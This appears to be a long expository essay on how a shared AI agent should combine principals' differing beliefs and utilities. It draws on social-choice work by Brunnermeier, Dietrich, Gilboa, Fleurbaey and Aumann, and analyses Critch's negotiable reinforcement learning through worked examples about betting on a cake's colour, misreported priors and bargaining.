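Brunnermeier and colleagues require more agreement between beliefs and rely less on what the parties want. Their planner considers every weighted average of the individuals' beliefs. For fixed utility weights, one option is "belief-neutral superior" to another if its expected weighted sum of utilities is at least as high under every such average and higher under at least one.

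With equal weights, keeping the pillow is superior to betting, since the bet costs $50 under any belief. Keeping the money is also superior to Ann and Bob's bet on the weather, since their utilities total 10 if they bet and about 14.1 if they don't. The no-betting test did not rank these options. Abigail and Bart's investment passed that test, but it is inferior here because every mixture of their beliefs gives state 3 zero probability.

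This ranking can depend on the utility weights. Under Stiglitz's beliefs, he gains 35 from the pillow bet and Wilson loses 85. If society gives Stiglitz more than 85/35, or about 2.4, times Wilson's weight, it approves of the bet under Stiglitz's beliefs and disapproves of it under Wilson's, so the two options have no ranking.

A second version of the criterion avoids choosing weights. An arrangement is "belief-neutral Pareto inefficient" if, under every average of the individuals' beliefs, some alternative would benefit at least one person and harm nobody. By Stiglitz's beliefs, the pillow bet transfers an average of $80 from Wilson to him, and replacing the pillow then costs him an average of $45. Wilson could instead pay him $80 and leave the pillow intact, saving him the $45. By Wilson's beliefs, Stiglitz should pay Wilson instead. Some alternative is better under every average of their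 beliefs, although it is not always the same one.

The criterion is sometimes inconclusive. Suppose Wilson thinks the pillow is poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to society. The total value of the bet is then positive under Wilson's beliefs but negative under Stiglitz's. In such cases, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene.

They also show that agreement about an average can justify a rule that nobody would choose for themselves. Suppose all drivers know that one in ten will have an accident, but each puts their own risk at one in a hundred. Wearing a seat belt lowers a driver's utility by 1 and prevents a loss of 20 in an accident. Each driver expects a benefit of only 0.2, so none of them wears one. But the average benefit is 2 under any belief that matches the agreed accident rate, so a society that gives everyone's utility equal weight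 should require seat belts.

Both versions ignore what people prefer given their own beliefs, which Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge is paternalistic. They justify this by assuming that the planner knows some of the beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence, but not which ones. They set aside disagreements that arise only from different priors. Negotiable reinforcement learning concerns these disagreements, so this defence does not show that its principals should be overruled.

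*Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on their approach and studies which belief a planner should select if the individuals' models of the world may all be wrong.

### Combining beliefs before or after new evidence

Once society has combined its members' beliefs, it must also respond to evidence. Suppose Ann gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.2. They then see evidence that both consider four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies each person's odds in favour by 4, so Ann's rise from 4 to 16 and Bob's from 1/4 to 1.

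| | Ann | Bob | Average | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Combine first, then update | | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Update first, then combine | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Geometric pooling multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. With equal weights and two possibilities, society's odds are the square root of the product of Ann's and Bob's. They are √(4 × 1/4) = 1 before the evidence and √(16 × 1) = 4 afterwards. The evidence multiplies society's odds by 4, just as it does Ann's and Bob's, so society gets the same result whether it combines or updates first.

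A society that averages its members' latest opinions can lose money by making trades at two different times. Suppose a claim pays 1 if the hypothesis is true. Before the evidence appears, the society calculates that the claim would be worth 0.80 if it did, so it agrees to buy the claim for 0.79 in that case. Once the evidence appears and the members update, the society values the claim at 0.72 and sells it for 0.73, losing 0.06 overall.

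#### Why the weights become powers

Dietrich studies rules that turn any list of the members' preferences into preferences for society. The members and society all maximise expected utility. He keeps the members' utility functions fixed, lets their beliefs vary, and imposes three conditions:

- If everyone learns the same event, society's new preferences are its old ones updated by Bayes' rule.
- If everyone has the same beliefs about all events, society must respect unanimous indifference.
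- Small changes in the members' preferences do not cause jumps in society's.

He proves that society's utility must be a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its probability for each state s must be

p₀(s) = p₁(s)^v₁ × … × pₙ(s)^vₙ / K.

The powers v₁, …, vₙ are zero or positive and add up to one, and K makes the probabilities add up to one. The theorem covers any finite number of states except two.

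To see where the powers come from, suppose everyone learns that the true state is either s or t. Each member's belief then consists only of the odds of s against t. By the first condition, learning this does not change society's odds between the two states, so those odds must depend only on the members' odds.

With a third state, u, each person's odds of s against u are their odds of s against t multiplied by their odds of t against u. The same must hold for society, so applying the combining rule to the products of people's odds must give the product of the combined odds. The only continuous rules that do so raise each person's odds to a fixed power and multiply the results. If everyone has the same odds, society must share them, so the powers add up to one. With only two states, this argument doesn't apply, and averaging can also meet the conditions.

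#### Averages with a memory

A society can combine averaging with Bayes' rule if it averages its members' priors once and then updates that average. In the example, its probability moves from 0.50 to 0.80. The new probability is still an average of Ann's and Bob's updated beliefs, but with different weights: 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.80.

The new weights reflect how well Ann and Bob predicted the evidence. If the evidence has probability 0.8 when the hypothesis is true and 0.2 when it is false, Ann gave it probability 0.68 and Bob gave it 0.32. In negotiable reinforcement learning, multiplying the weights by these probabilities shifts priority between principals. Here it changes only how much society relies on each person's beliefs, and Ann's utility keeps its original weight.

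Dietrich's theorem excludes this method because his rules use only the members' current preferences. Two groups with the same opinions today may need different weights because their members made different predictions in the past. He notes that making the weights depend on current preferences solves the problem only if one person's beliefs get all the weight.

#### The cost of geometric pooling

Geometric pooling can override an agreed probability. Suppose Ann and Bob give three candidates in an election these chances:

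| Candidate | Ann | Bob | Average | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.235 |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.235 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.529 |

Both think the third candidate will probably lose, but society thinks she will probably win. Society therefore violates the 2004 condition for bets on her victory. Dietrich conjectures that no rule can satisfy both that condition and his own unless it takes all of society's beliefs from one person.

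He defends the weaker condition by arguing that agreement about a probability can itself be spurious. Two groups of voters may both expect British withdrawal from the European Union to harm the economy. One group thinks the government's advisers predicted harm and were right, while the other thinks the advisers denied there would be harm and were wrong. The groups' agreement depends on contradictory beliefs about the advisers, so it may be no better a guide than agreement to fight a duel.

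Geometric pooling also depends on how finely we divide the states. Suppose Ann gives rain a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.2, so society gives it 0.5. We then divide dry weather into windy and calm. Ann gives these 0.18 and 0.02, and Bob gives them 0.08 and 0.72. Society's probability of rain rises to 0.625, although neither has changed their mind about rain. Averaging would keep it at 0.5. Dietrich accepts this as an advantage of averaging, but points out that people often do revise their beliefs when they become aware of finer distinctions.

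### Agreement because of missing information

People may also agree on a probability because each of them lacks what the other knows. Mongin and Pivato called this "complementary ignorance" in 2020. The following case is a simplified version of an example in Pivato and Tchouante. A machine has one of four faults. Ann's tests have ruled out all but faults 1 and 4, and Bob's have ruled out all but faults 2 and 4:

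| | Fault 1 | Fault 2 | Fault 3 | Fault 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Bob | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |

They agree that fault 4 is unlikely, but their combined results prove that it is the cause. The 2004 condition still requires society to respect their agreement, and averaging their probabilities gives fault 4 only 1/4. Pivato and Tchouante observe that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would already know enough to combine their information.

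Geometric pooling gets this case right. If both people have positive weight, it assigns probability zero to any state that either rules out, so only fault 4 remains. But it would do the same if Bob had ruled out fault 1 from prejudice rather than by a test.

Pivato and Tchouante argue that the theorem that determines the utility weights should not also determine society's beliefs, because the best way to combine beliefs depends on where they came from. Unlike the weights, which are an ethical matter, the beliefs are a question of evidence.

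#### Gambles on distant decimal places

To separate the two problems, they use events about which almost everyone must agree. The mathematician Henri Poincaré had used such events to explain why people trust a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it will spin. Suppose an instrument will show a number between 0 and 1. Ann expects a high number and Bob a low one, with probability densities 2x and 2(1 − x). They disagree about the first decimal digit, but hardly at all about later ones:

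| Digit | Ann's probability that it is even | Bob's probability that it is even |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| Third | 0.4995 | 0.5005 |

Both probabilities approach one half as we go to later digits. Pivato and Tchouante call this "almost-objective uncertainty", a term from the economist Mark Machina. We can construct gambles with any odds by choosing suitable sets of digits.

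Their Pareto condition applies only to sequences of such gambles. If everyone prefers one sequence to another by a margin that does not vanish as the digits become more distant, society must not have the opposite preference. If there are two lotteries that everyone strictly ranks in the same order, society satisfies this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities with no negative weights. The condition does not restrict society's beliefs.

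Private information does not create false agreements about these gambles. If Ann learns that the number is above 0.5, she changes her view of the first digit but still gives a distant digit a 50% chance of being even. The theorem also covers people who use a range of probabilities and value an act somewhere between its lowest and highest expected utility over that range. Zuber's impossibility result ruled out many such preferences under the full Pareto condition.

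Under this condition, however, unanimous preferences constrain society very little. Even if Ann and Bob both prefer a vaccination programme and agree on every relevant probability, the condition does not require society to adopt it. The condition also relies on preferences about an endless sequence of gambles, which requires infinitely many states.

A simpler alternative in the same paper keeps the 2004 condition but applies it only when society also shares the individuals' probabilities. This too gives a weighted sum of utilities without fixing society's beliefs, but it is vulnerable to complementary ignorance. The condition on acts with two outcomes, which made society's belief a true average, has the same problem. In the example of the machine, Ann and Bob would both rather win a prize if the fault is not number 4, and society would have to agree.

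### A society with several beliefs

Society could also treat its members' disagreement as a reason to be unsure of the probabilities. In *Utilitarian Preferences with Multiple Priors* (2016), Shiri Alon and Gabrielle Gayer assume that each individual has one probability assignment but allow society to have a set of them. Society judges each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. Under two Pareto-type conditions, society's utility is a weighted average of the individuals' utilities, and every probability assignment in its set is a weighted average of theirs. If all the individuals give an event the same probability, so does every assignment in society's set.

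For Ann and Bob, society's probabilities of rain might run from 0.3 to 0.6. A project that produces a total utility of 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, and one that produces 10 if it is dry and nothing otherwise is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. Society therefore prefers a certain total of 4.5 to either project.

But if a fair coin decides between the two projects, the expected total is 5 whether or not it rains, so society prefers the coin toss to the certain 4.5. An expected-utility maximiser who preferred 4.5 to each project would also prefer it to any gamble between them. Alon and Gayer's society therefore violates the independence axiom, one of the premises of Harsanyi's theorem. Pivato and Tchouante object that such models generally assume a particular attitude to uncertainty. They argue that how cautious society should be is a separate question from whose interests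 count and what the evidence supports.

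## Whether a bet on opposed beliefs benefits both parties

The cake that Alice and Bob's robot divides shows where the two approaches part. Alice is 90 per cent sure that it is red, Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green, and both would rather let the colour decide who gets all of it than have half each:

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Total utility if red | Total utility if green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
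| Colour decides | 27 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Split | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

Their expectations from the bet add up to 54, but the bet never yields a total of more than 30. Each of the rules described so far gives a result for this case:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Society with equal weights and averaged beliefs | splits the cake |
| Negotiable reinforcement learning with equal starting weights | lets the colour decide |
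| No-betting condition | ranks neither policy above the other |
| Belief-neutral criterion with equal weights | ranks the split above the bet |

The society would split the cake whatever probability it gave to red, because the split has the higher total utility for either colour. The no-betting condition ranks neither option above the other. It does not favour the bet, because no single probability of red would make both people gain from it. Alice gains only if the probability is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. It does not favour the split, because both of them prefer the bet.

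### The argument from consent

Economists usually defend voluntary trade on the grounds that if two people choose to trade, we can infer that both are better off, so we have no reason to interfere. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) summarise this defence in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* before they criticise it. An outsider who has not seen the cake cannot tell either Alice or Bob that their belief about its colour is wrong, and each expects to lose 7 units of utility if they are forced to split it.

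A person's choice may not benefit them, even when beliefs play no part. Mongin gives the example of smokers who prefer to keep smoking although stopping would be better for them on the whole. He therefore separates the Pareto principle from two others that people often confuse with it. One is that society should choose whatever gives everybody more welfare, and the other is democratic sovereignty, the principle that a unanimous decision of the citizens should take effect. Mongin thinks that agreement for opposite reasons probably creates a problem for democratic sovereignty too, but not one serious enough to call that principle into question.

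On this view, an observer may have no reason to think the bet is good for Alice and Bob but still have no right to stop it. Critics of such bets have been cautious about intervening. Gilboa told the Global Network for Advanced Management (2015) that his paper on the no-betting condition was meant to give economists reasons to rethink their methods of analysis. The paper does not offer practical advice on regulating financial markets.

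### A bet instead of a fight

Arguing for the bet in a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Critch pointed out that people compare a joint plan with what they would get without it, and that a mediator does not know exactly how good that fallback is. If a plan could be improved for one party without making the other worse off, it may needlessly fall short of somebody's fallback. A Pareto-optimal plan avoids this and so makes cooperation more likely.

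To illustrate the argument with the cake, suppose that Alice and Bob will fight over it unless they reach an agreement. Fighting reduces each one's utility by 3 units, and each is 90 per cent sure of winning. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 27 + 0.1 × (−3) = 24 from the fight.

| | Alice expects | Bob expects | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Split | 20 | 20 | 40 |
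| Colour decides | 27 | 27 | 30 |

If the only offer is a split, Alice and Bob both refuse it and fight. They both accept the bet, which raises the total from 24 to 30. The bet is also better than the fight under the no-betting condition, because if they both thought that the two colours were equally likely and that each was equally likely to win the fight, each would expect 15 from the bet and 12 from the fight.

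The fight is also a bet on opposed beliefs, and a more wasteful one. Critch and Russell worry about an arms race between nations, which could have the same structure if each side is confident of winning. The argument is much weaker where the fallback is peaceful. If Alice and Bob could each get 22 for certain by going their separate ways, both would still choose the bet, exchanging a certain total of 44 for a total of 30. The bet would then make at least one of them worse off without preventing any conflict.

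### At least one of them is mistaken

The first objection to the bet is that Alice's and Bob's probabilities cannot both be right, as Gilboa and colleagues argued about the bet on oil. If Alice were certain of red and Bob were certain of green, the robot would prove one of them wrong as soon as it saw the cake. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, seeing the cake would prove neither of them wrong, because each allowed for both colors.

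Gayer and colleagues make the same point with a ring that sells for $100. They see no problem with the sale if the buyer finds the ring beautiful, but they do see one if he thinks it will let him foresee the future and the seller disagrees. In the cake example, nobody can say in advance who is wrong.

Gayer and colleagues also imagine a father whose daughter asks for advice about a bet. He tells her that if she trusts her own judgement, she must think the other person is making a mistake and that she is taking advantage of it. In Alice's view, Bob is giving up a certain 20 for an expected 0.1 × 30 = 3. If she cared about his interests, she would tell him to refuse, and Bob has the same reason to warn her.

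This leads Gayer and colleagues to a stricter test than the no-betting condition. Under their test, called unanimity Pareto, each person must expect everyone involved to gain. The bet on the cake fails this test, and some ordinary business deals may too. In their example, an entrepreneur named Ada is willing to work sixteen hours a day for three years in return for half the profits of a new company. She thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of success. Babbage, who puts up the money, thinks the chance is 30 per cent and still expects to gain. The deal meets the no-betting condition because both gain if the chance is 90 per cent. But if Babbage thinks that a 30 per cent chance of success makes Ada's reward too small for what she gives up, the deal fails the stricter test.

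A rule that stopped investors from backing founders more optimistic than themselves would prevent much useful work. The father's complaint is also somewhat weaker if nobody hides anything. The papers on negotiable reinforcement learning assume that each principal knows what the other believes, so Bob has heard Alice's opinion of the cake and still wants the bet.

### Judging the bet by its results

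Another objection does not depend on who is mistaken. Some economists, among them Peter Hammond, apply the Pareto principle to final outcomes and reject it for uncertain prospects when people's probabilities differ. As Mongin explains, this ex post school holds that society should maximise expected utility using its own probabilities, but does not say where those probabilities should come from. That gap does not matter for the cake, because the bet leaves one person with all of it and the other with none, whatever the cake's colour.

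Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, supports this way of judging with a thought experiment about someone who ranks outcomes exactly as society does and knows everything about the world. If this person would choose the split whether the cake is red or green, society can work out what they would advise without knowing the colour, and should follow that advice.

Fleurbaey adds that welfare economists normally give informed preferences priority over uninformed ones. If Alice and Bob knew the colour, they would never both want the bet, since the loser would prefer half the cake. He makes this point about people who share the same beliefs, so it also applies to a fair coin toss. Alice and Bob's differing beliefs are a further reason to discount their agreement to bet.

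His own rule replaces each outcome with the level of utility that society would consider just as good if everyone had it, and then averages these levels using society's probabilities. One version calculates each level by taking the square root of each person's utility, averaging the roots and squaring the result. The bet then scores ((√30 + √0)/2)² = 7.5 for either colour, and the split scores 20.

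The split does better than the bet even without this concern for equality. The plain average is 15 for the bet and 20 for the split, because each person values half a cake at two thirds of a whole one. If half a cake were worth only 15, the averages would be equal, and only a preference for equality would count against the bet.

Caring about equality in this way has a drawback, which Fleurbaey treats as a serious challenge to his approach. Suppose Ann and Bob are each sure of a utility of 2, and Ann can exchange hers for an even chance of 4.2 or 0.2. Her expected utility from the gamble is 2.2, so she wants to accept, and Bob's utility stays at 2 either way. But under the square-root rule the gamble scores about 1.93 and the status quo scores 2, so society rejects the gamble.

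Fleurbaey proves that a society can accept the thought experiment's conclusion and also respect such private gambles only if it ranks options by a sum of expected utilities with fixed weights. The proof uses only society's probabilities. With equal weights, this society lets Ann gamble and still splits the cake.

Mongin reports another criticism of the ex post school and finds it powerful. The outcomes in these models are not really final. Alice's utility of 20 for half a cake is a forecast of how much she will enjoy it, and the outcome of a treaty is even less certain. If society should distrust agreement about uncertain prospects, it is unclear why it should trust agreement about outcomes that are also uncertain.

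Mongin also thinks that spurious unanimity can arise without any uncertainty. In a variant of his bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the country's traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. One group wants only the first effect and the other group wants only the second, but each wants its favoured effect enough to accept both. Mongin denies that their agreement settles whether the bridge is good. These arguments weaken the special status of ex post unanimity, but they do not weaken the objection to the bet on the cake, because that objection rests on comparing totals.

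### Fairness and cooperation

Critch's theorem describes what a Pareto-optimal agent must do, but does not address whether its owners should want such an agent. Critch does not present it as a recommendation. He told Filan, "I don't think that's how you should do things," and called the theorem partly a negative result.

To show what can go wrong, he imagined a guest who agrees to record an interview using software the guest knows little about. The host knows that the company behind the software does not respect privacy. The guest agrees only because he falsely believes that it does, and he later regrets agreeing. This agreement settles one bet, but an agent that follows the theorem settles one at every step, so an owner with inaccurate beliefs keeps losing priority.

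Critch therefore sees a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. The plans that look best to everyone at the start also reward whoever had the more accurate beliefs at that point. When Filan asked how the work might do harm, Critch described people agreeing to the formula because it looks excellent by their own beliefs, and some of them then losing badly. He thought this unlikely. He would add fairness as a constraint, but said he did not know the right balance.

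Filan replied that people seem broadly content with institutions that reward the better informed, such as the stock market. Critch disagreed, mentioning the Occupy Wall Street protests and arguing that the market concentrates resources among the people and institutions best at predicting it. Filan pointed out that someone who knows little about individual companies can buy a share of the whole market through an index fund. A shared agent offers similar protection, since an owner whose predictions always match the weighted average of all the owners' predictions keeps the same share of the total weight. But this does not help an owner who is confident and wrong, because she sees no need for protection.

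A reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues doubted that people would accept an efficient but unfair policy, and still doubted it after reading the authors' response. The reviewer gave only an impression of how people behave, but the objection is more convincing for a long series of cakes than for a single one, because one owner may end up with nearly all of them.

A partial bet can reduce the conflict between fairness and cooperation. In the example with the fight, the robot could let the colour decide with probability 0.6 and otherwise split the cake. Each person would expect 0.6 × 27 + 0.4 × 20 = 24.2, just above the 24 they expect from fighting, and the total would average 34 instead of 30. The policy is not Pareto-optimal, because both would prefer the full bet. It is also riskier, because they will fight if the mediator has underestimated what either person expects from fighting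 by more than 0.2.

### What the answer depends on

Much depends on whether the parties can divide the stakes. If nobody can cut the cake, someone has to go without, and the total is 30 whoever gets it. Alice and Bob each expect 27 if the colour decides and 15 if they toss a coin. The outcomes give no reason to prefer the coin, since either method leaves one person with everything. The coin's only advantage is that it gives both a real chance, whereas Bob has none under the bet if the baker makes only red cakes. If the parties can share the stakes, as they can with money or a machine's working time, sharing may produce a higher total than the bet.

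The size of the possible loss also matters. Suppose that going without cake is worth −50 instead of 0. Alice still expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (−50) = 22 from the bet and prefers it to the split, as does Bob. If the two colours are in fact equally likely, each gets −10 on average. Alice's consent protects her from losses that she takes seriously, but not from one whose probability she greatly underestimates. The case for limiting the stakes is therefore stronger when the loser could not recover, even if both parties accept the risk.

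Consent also counts for less when the people who agree to the bet will not bear the loss. Gilboa said in an interview with the Global Network for Advanced Management that traders may invest other people's money differently from their own. Governments that share a powerful AI system would likewise be risking their citizens' interests, and some of those citizens may agree with the other government about what the system will encounter.

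## Whether disagreement, honesty and commitment can be assumed

The rule that shifts weight towards the better predictor suits principals who still disagree after hearing each other out, tell the agent what they really believe, and cannot back out once they start to lose. Any of these conditions may fail to hold.

### Whether informed people can keep disagreeing

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if they have seen quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

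The proof starts from the smallest set of possible states that Alice and Bob commonly know to contain the true one. Alice's private evidence divides this set into parts, and she would give the event the same probability in every part, because otherwise her probability would not be common knowledge. Her probability given only the whole set is an average over the parts, so it is that same number. The same reasoning applies to Bob. Since they share a prior, their probabilities given only the whole set are equal, and so their actual probabilities are equal too.

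Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. In a version of Aumann's example, someone draws one of four cards at random, and Alice and Bob want to know whether it is card 1 or card 4. Alice learns whether it is one of the first two cards or one of the last two. Bob learns only whether it is card 4. The card is card 1, so Alice gives the event a probability of one half and Bob gives it one third, and each can work out the other's figure. But Bob cannot rule out card 3, and if it were card 3, Alice would not know his figure. Suppose he now tells her his figure. If the card were card 3, her probability would fall to zero. When she instead repeats "one half", Bob can rule out card 3, and his probability also becomes one half.

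*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reports that similar results hold under much weaker assumptions. For example, two people who are nearly certain of each other's opinions can differ only slightly. These results depend heavily on a common prior. Negotiable reinforcement learning assumes that the principals' priors differ, so it does not conflict with Aumann's theorem.

A separate dispute is whether rational people can have different priors. Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. If he was right, every disagreement that stops his aggregation theorem from holding comes from missing information or faulty reasoning. Aumann was less sure, because people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly, though they may suspect each other of bias.

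#### Where priors come from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks what people can consistently believe about the origins of their priors. He gives each person a "pre-prior", which describes what she would believe before learning anyone's prior, including her own. His condition of pre-rationality requires her prior to equal her pre-prior updated on who received which prior.

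Suppose Alice thinks that one version of a gene makes people expect a red cake and another makes them expect a green one, and that by chance she inherited the red version and Bob the green. Her pre-prior must then make red 90 per cent likely given this inheritance. If they had inherited the opposite versions, her prior for red would have been 10 per cent, so her pre-prior must make red 10 per cent likely in that case. But inheritance has nothing to do with the colour of the cake, so red should be equally likely in both cases. Alice can keep her 90 per cent only by believing that she was more likely to inherit the red version if the cake was going to be red.

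Hanson thinks the usual scientific accounts of genes and culture give little support to beliefs of this kind. His argument still allows people to have different priors if they also disagree about where those priors came from. Someone could also reject the condition, because a pre-prior is itself a belief with an origin, and nobody can justify every starting point by an earlier one.

Critch told Filan that both of Aumann's assumptions are far from realistic. People get their priors from their genes and culture before they have met many people unlike themselves. They also rarely have common knowledge of what they disagree about. Two people arguing about privacy from AI systems might conclude that they disagree about whether people will end up distressed, without noticing that they mean different things by "distressed". In Critch's experience, talking longer always uncovers some confusion or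 difference in information.

The first part of this reply explains why priors differ but does not address whether they should. It attributes the differences to genes and culture, which Hanson thinks cannot justify them. That may not matter to someone designing a machine for people as they are. The second part is a problem for Critch's own theorem, because Critch and Russell call it "critical" that the principals have common knowledge of each other's priors. If further conversation would always change somebody's mind, the robot may settle bets that Alice and Bob would have called off if they had talked longer.

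People also change their minds by thinking, without any new observation. The framework leaves this out by treating the principals as ideal Bayesians, which Critch regards as a major shortcoming.

### Buying information instead of betting

Suppose Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, but knows that Bob has looked at it. She proposes that she get the whole cake if it is red and Bob get it if it is green. If he refuses, they split it, which is worth 20 to her. Bob will accept only if he has seen that the cake is green, so his willingness to bet is evidence about the colour. Alice therefore expects 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18 from proposing the bet, which is less than the 20 she would get without proposing it.

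The same can happen when neither has looked but each partly trusts the other's judgement. Suppose Alice's probability of red settles halfway between 0.9 and Bob's probability, and Bob's settles halfway between 0.1 and hers. Alice's must then be about 0.63 and Bob's about 0.37. Each expects 0.63 × 30, or about 19, from the bet and so prefers to split the cake.

Critch suggests a procedure in which each principal states their belief as a function of the other's, and the agent finds a pair of beliefs that fits both functions. He points out that more than one pair may fit. For example, if Alice and Bob each adopted the other's opinion, any shared probability would fit.

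Information is worth trading for when it helps the agent choose. Suppose only one of two shops has a cake, and the robot has time to visit only one. Alice thinks the shops are equally likely to have it, but Bob has phoned and knows which one does. If the robot guesses and splits whatever it finds, Alice's expected utility is 10. If Bob reveals the right shop, she gets 20. If he asked for the whole cake one time in four in return, she would still gain, with an expected utility of 15, and his would be 22.5.

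Critch describes this kind of exchange as Alice giving up some of her weight for Bob's information. In the interview he hoped that institutions in charge of powerful AI systems would share information until they all knew the same things, perhaps with a small reward for those that started with more. But the bet on the cake gives Bob a reason to keep quiet or lie, whereas in the shops example he also wants the robot to find the cake.

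### False reports

The robot needs each principal's prior for its calculations, but only the principal knows what that prior is. The rule does not always prevent principals from misreporting their priors. One reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues thought it did, because principals have an interest in supplying a model that predicts the observations well, but a small change to the cake example provides a counterexample.

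Alice is still 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, but Bob now thinks red is 40 per cent likely. They have fixed equal starting weights in advance. If Bob reports his belief honestly, the robot compares these scores:

| Action | Score if red | Score if green |
|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | ½ × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5 | ½ × 0.1 × 30 = 1.5 |
| Split | ½ × (0.9 + 0.4) × 20 = 13 | ½ × (0.1 + 0.6) × 20 = 7 |
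| All to Bob | ½ × 0.4 × 30 = 6 | ½ × 0.6 × 30 = 9 |

Alice gets a red cake and Bob gets a green one. By his own belief, Bob expects 0.6 × 30 = 18.

If he instead claims that red is 55 per cent likely, splitting a red cake scores 14.5 and giving it to Alice still scores 13.5, so the robot splits it. A green cake still goes to Bob, because that scores 6.75 and splitting it scores 5.5. Judged by what he really believes, Bob now expects 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 30 = 26. Alice's expectation falls from 27 to 0.9 × 20 = 18. The full range of reports gives the following results:

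| Bob's reported probability of red | If red | If green | Bob expects | Alice expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | all to Alice | all to Bob | 18 | 27 |
| 45% to 80% | split | all to Bob | 26 | 18 |
| 80% to 95% | split | split | 20 | 20 |
| Above 95% | split | all to Alice | 8 | 21 |

Bob gains because honest reporting would leave him with more weight than he needs after a green cake and too little after a red one. He needs two thirds of the total weight to get the whole of a green cake, and one third to get half of a red cake. If he reports honestly, he has 86 per cent after green but only 31 per cent after red. If he reports 55 per cent, he has 82 per cent after green and 38 per cent after red, which is enough in both cases.

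The reviewer's argument works better when a principal is one of many and the agent is dividing money. If Bob has logarithmic utility and a tiny share of the total weight, his report barely affects anyone else's share, and he does best by telling the truth. If he shares the money only with Alice and they start with equal weights, he does best by reporting about 64 per cent.

Over a long series of cakes, a false prior also leaves its owner with less weight than an honest one would, though the difference may be small. If Bob's real belief is correct, the logarithm of his relative weight would rise by about 0.75 per cake if he reported honestly and by about 0.71 if he reported 55 per cent. Reporting 46 per cent would bring him the same gain on the first cake as reporting 55 per cent, and he would lose even less weight later.

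#### Getting honest answers

Forecasters are sometimes paid according to their accuracy, under a rule that gives an honest forecast the highest expected payment. The robot could charge Bob k times the squared error of his report. Lying would then raise his expected charge by k times the squared difference between his report and his real belief. But a lie of just over 5 percentage points gains him 8 units, so k would have to be about 8/0.05² = 3,200 to deter it. Bob would then pay 1,152 units if the cake were red and 512 if it were green, although the cake is worth at most 30. An allocation rule that moved gradually from splitting the cake to giving it all away would need smaller charges.

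For the unsolved problem of honest reporting, Critch points to economic work by Leonid Hurwicz, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. A 1983 result by Myerson and Satterthwaite gives reason for caution. If a buyer and a seller each privately know what an object is worth to them, and it is uncertain whether a sale would be worthwhile, no scheme can simultaneously guarantee a sale exactly when it is worthwhile, keep both willing to take part and balance its own budget.

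Alice and Bob could avoid reporting beliefs by bargaining over policies instead. Each could judge a list of policies privately and say which ones were acceptable. This would also ease another reviewer's doubt that people can state their beliefs precisely enough for the rule to work. But either could still pretend to dislike a policy to get a better one.

### Bargaining over the starting weights

Even if nobody lies, Bob has reason to object to the equal weights. He expects 18 under them, but would get 20 if the robot always split the cake, a rule that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. The policy is still Pareto-optimal, because every alternative that is better for Bob is worse for Alice, who expects 27.

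If splitting the cake is what happens when negotiations fail, Bob will not accept equal weights. With honest beliefs, three of the available policies are relevant:

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Colour decides | 27 | 18 |
| Split if red, all to Bob if green | 18 | 26 |
| Always split | 20 | 20 |

Alice and Bob can both expect more from a robot that chooses at random between the first two than from one that always splits. If the robot picks the first with probability t, Alice expects 18 + 9t and Bob expects 26 − 8t, so both expect more than 20 whenever t is between 2/9 and 3/4. All these mixtures maximise the weighted sum at the same starting weight for Alice, 8/17, so the parties must again agree on the odds as well as the weights.

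The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. Here the product is (9t − 2)(6 − 8t), which is highest when t is about 0.49. Alice then expects about 22.4 and Bob about 22.1.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, prefers a bargaining solution of this kind to adding up utilities on a common scale, because maximizing the sum can leave someone worse off than no deal would. Alice's and Bob's utilities already run from 0 to 30, and weighting them equally leaves Bob worse off than no deal. Treutlein models cooperation between agents in distant parts of the universe who cannot communicate, and he assumes a common prior, but his objection to adding scaled utilities does not depend on either assumption.

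Nash's solution depends heavily on the fallback. If Alice falsely persuades Bob that she could get 24 without him, t rises to about 0.71, giving her an expected 24.4 and him 20.3. Critch warns that principals may exaggerate their alternatives for this reason. They may also make the fallback worse for the other side, for example by preparing to fight, to win larger concessions.

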